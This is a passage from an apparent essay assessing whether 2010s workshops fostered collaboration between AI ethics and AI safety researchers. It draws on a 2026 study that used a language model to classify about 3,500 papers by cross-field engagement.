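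Most of the evidence in the two tables is less favourable. Carey was already working with Everitt, who had thanked Chiappa for her help in 2019, so connections through DeepMind can explain the 2022 paper without any workshop. Hardt and Dragan were likewise connected through Berkeley. Authors can submit papers under the same heading in a call for papers without having a reason to read each other's work.

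The rival reading is that the venues only hosted two parallel programmes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence": groups share a conference but keep to separate tracks or panels, and divide the work without asking how the parts fit together. The description closely fits the 2015 symposium and the first AIES, but it does not fit causal modelling. It also fits Safe ML, despite its organisers' intentions, because their scheme gave fairness a place beside value alignment but produced no known joint work.

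Their 2026 study also shows that such work remained uncommon. They had a language model score 3,536 papers (1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety, minus 19 with no full text available) on two scales, one for how seriously each paper engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two.

| Type | Papers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% | Little engagement and little combination |
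| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | Combines concerns without discussing the other field's positions in depth |
| Critical bridging | 59 | Discusses the differences and combines the concerns |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | Engages in order to reject the other field's view |

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, while a low score shows only that a paper does not discuss them. A paper on fair decision trees, for example, has no particular reason to. The scoring was also difficult. Human readers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's on engagement (0.48 after correction for chance) and less on combination (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the readers saw the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent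 check.

In the study, about 40% of the safety papers mentioned ethics research, while 25% of the ethics papers mentioned safety, and ethics papers were over four times as likely to reject the other field outright. In the 2010s, too, the invitations had gone from safety to fairness. The 59 bridging papers were much more likely than other papers to deal with moral reasoning or with learning what people want, but none dealt with robustness, the subject that workshop organisers had most often offered as common ground. If the workshops had started a lasting collaboration on robustness, some trace of it should have appeared among those papers.

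The parallel-programmes reading therefore describes the events better. The lasting links between the communities owe more to laboratories and university departments that employed people from both sides. The conferences may still have helped in a way that leaves little evidence, by making researchers familiar with names and ideas they later came across at work. A fairer test would take everyone on the rosters from 2014 to 2019 and check whether pairs who shared an event went on to write together more often than similar pairs who did not, excluding pairs who already had the same employer.
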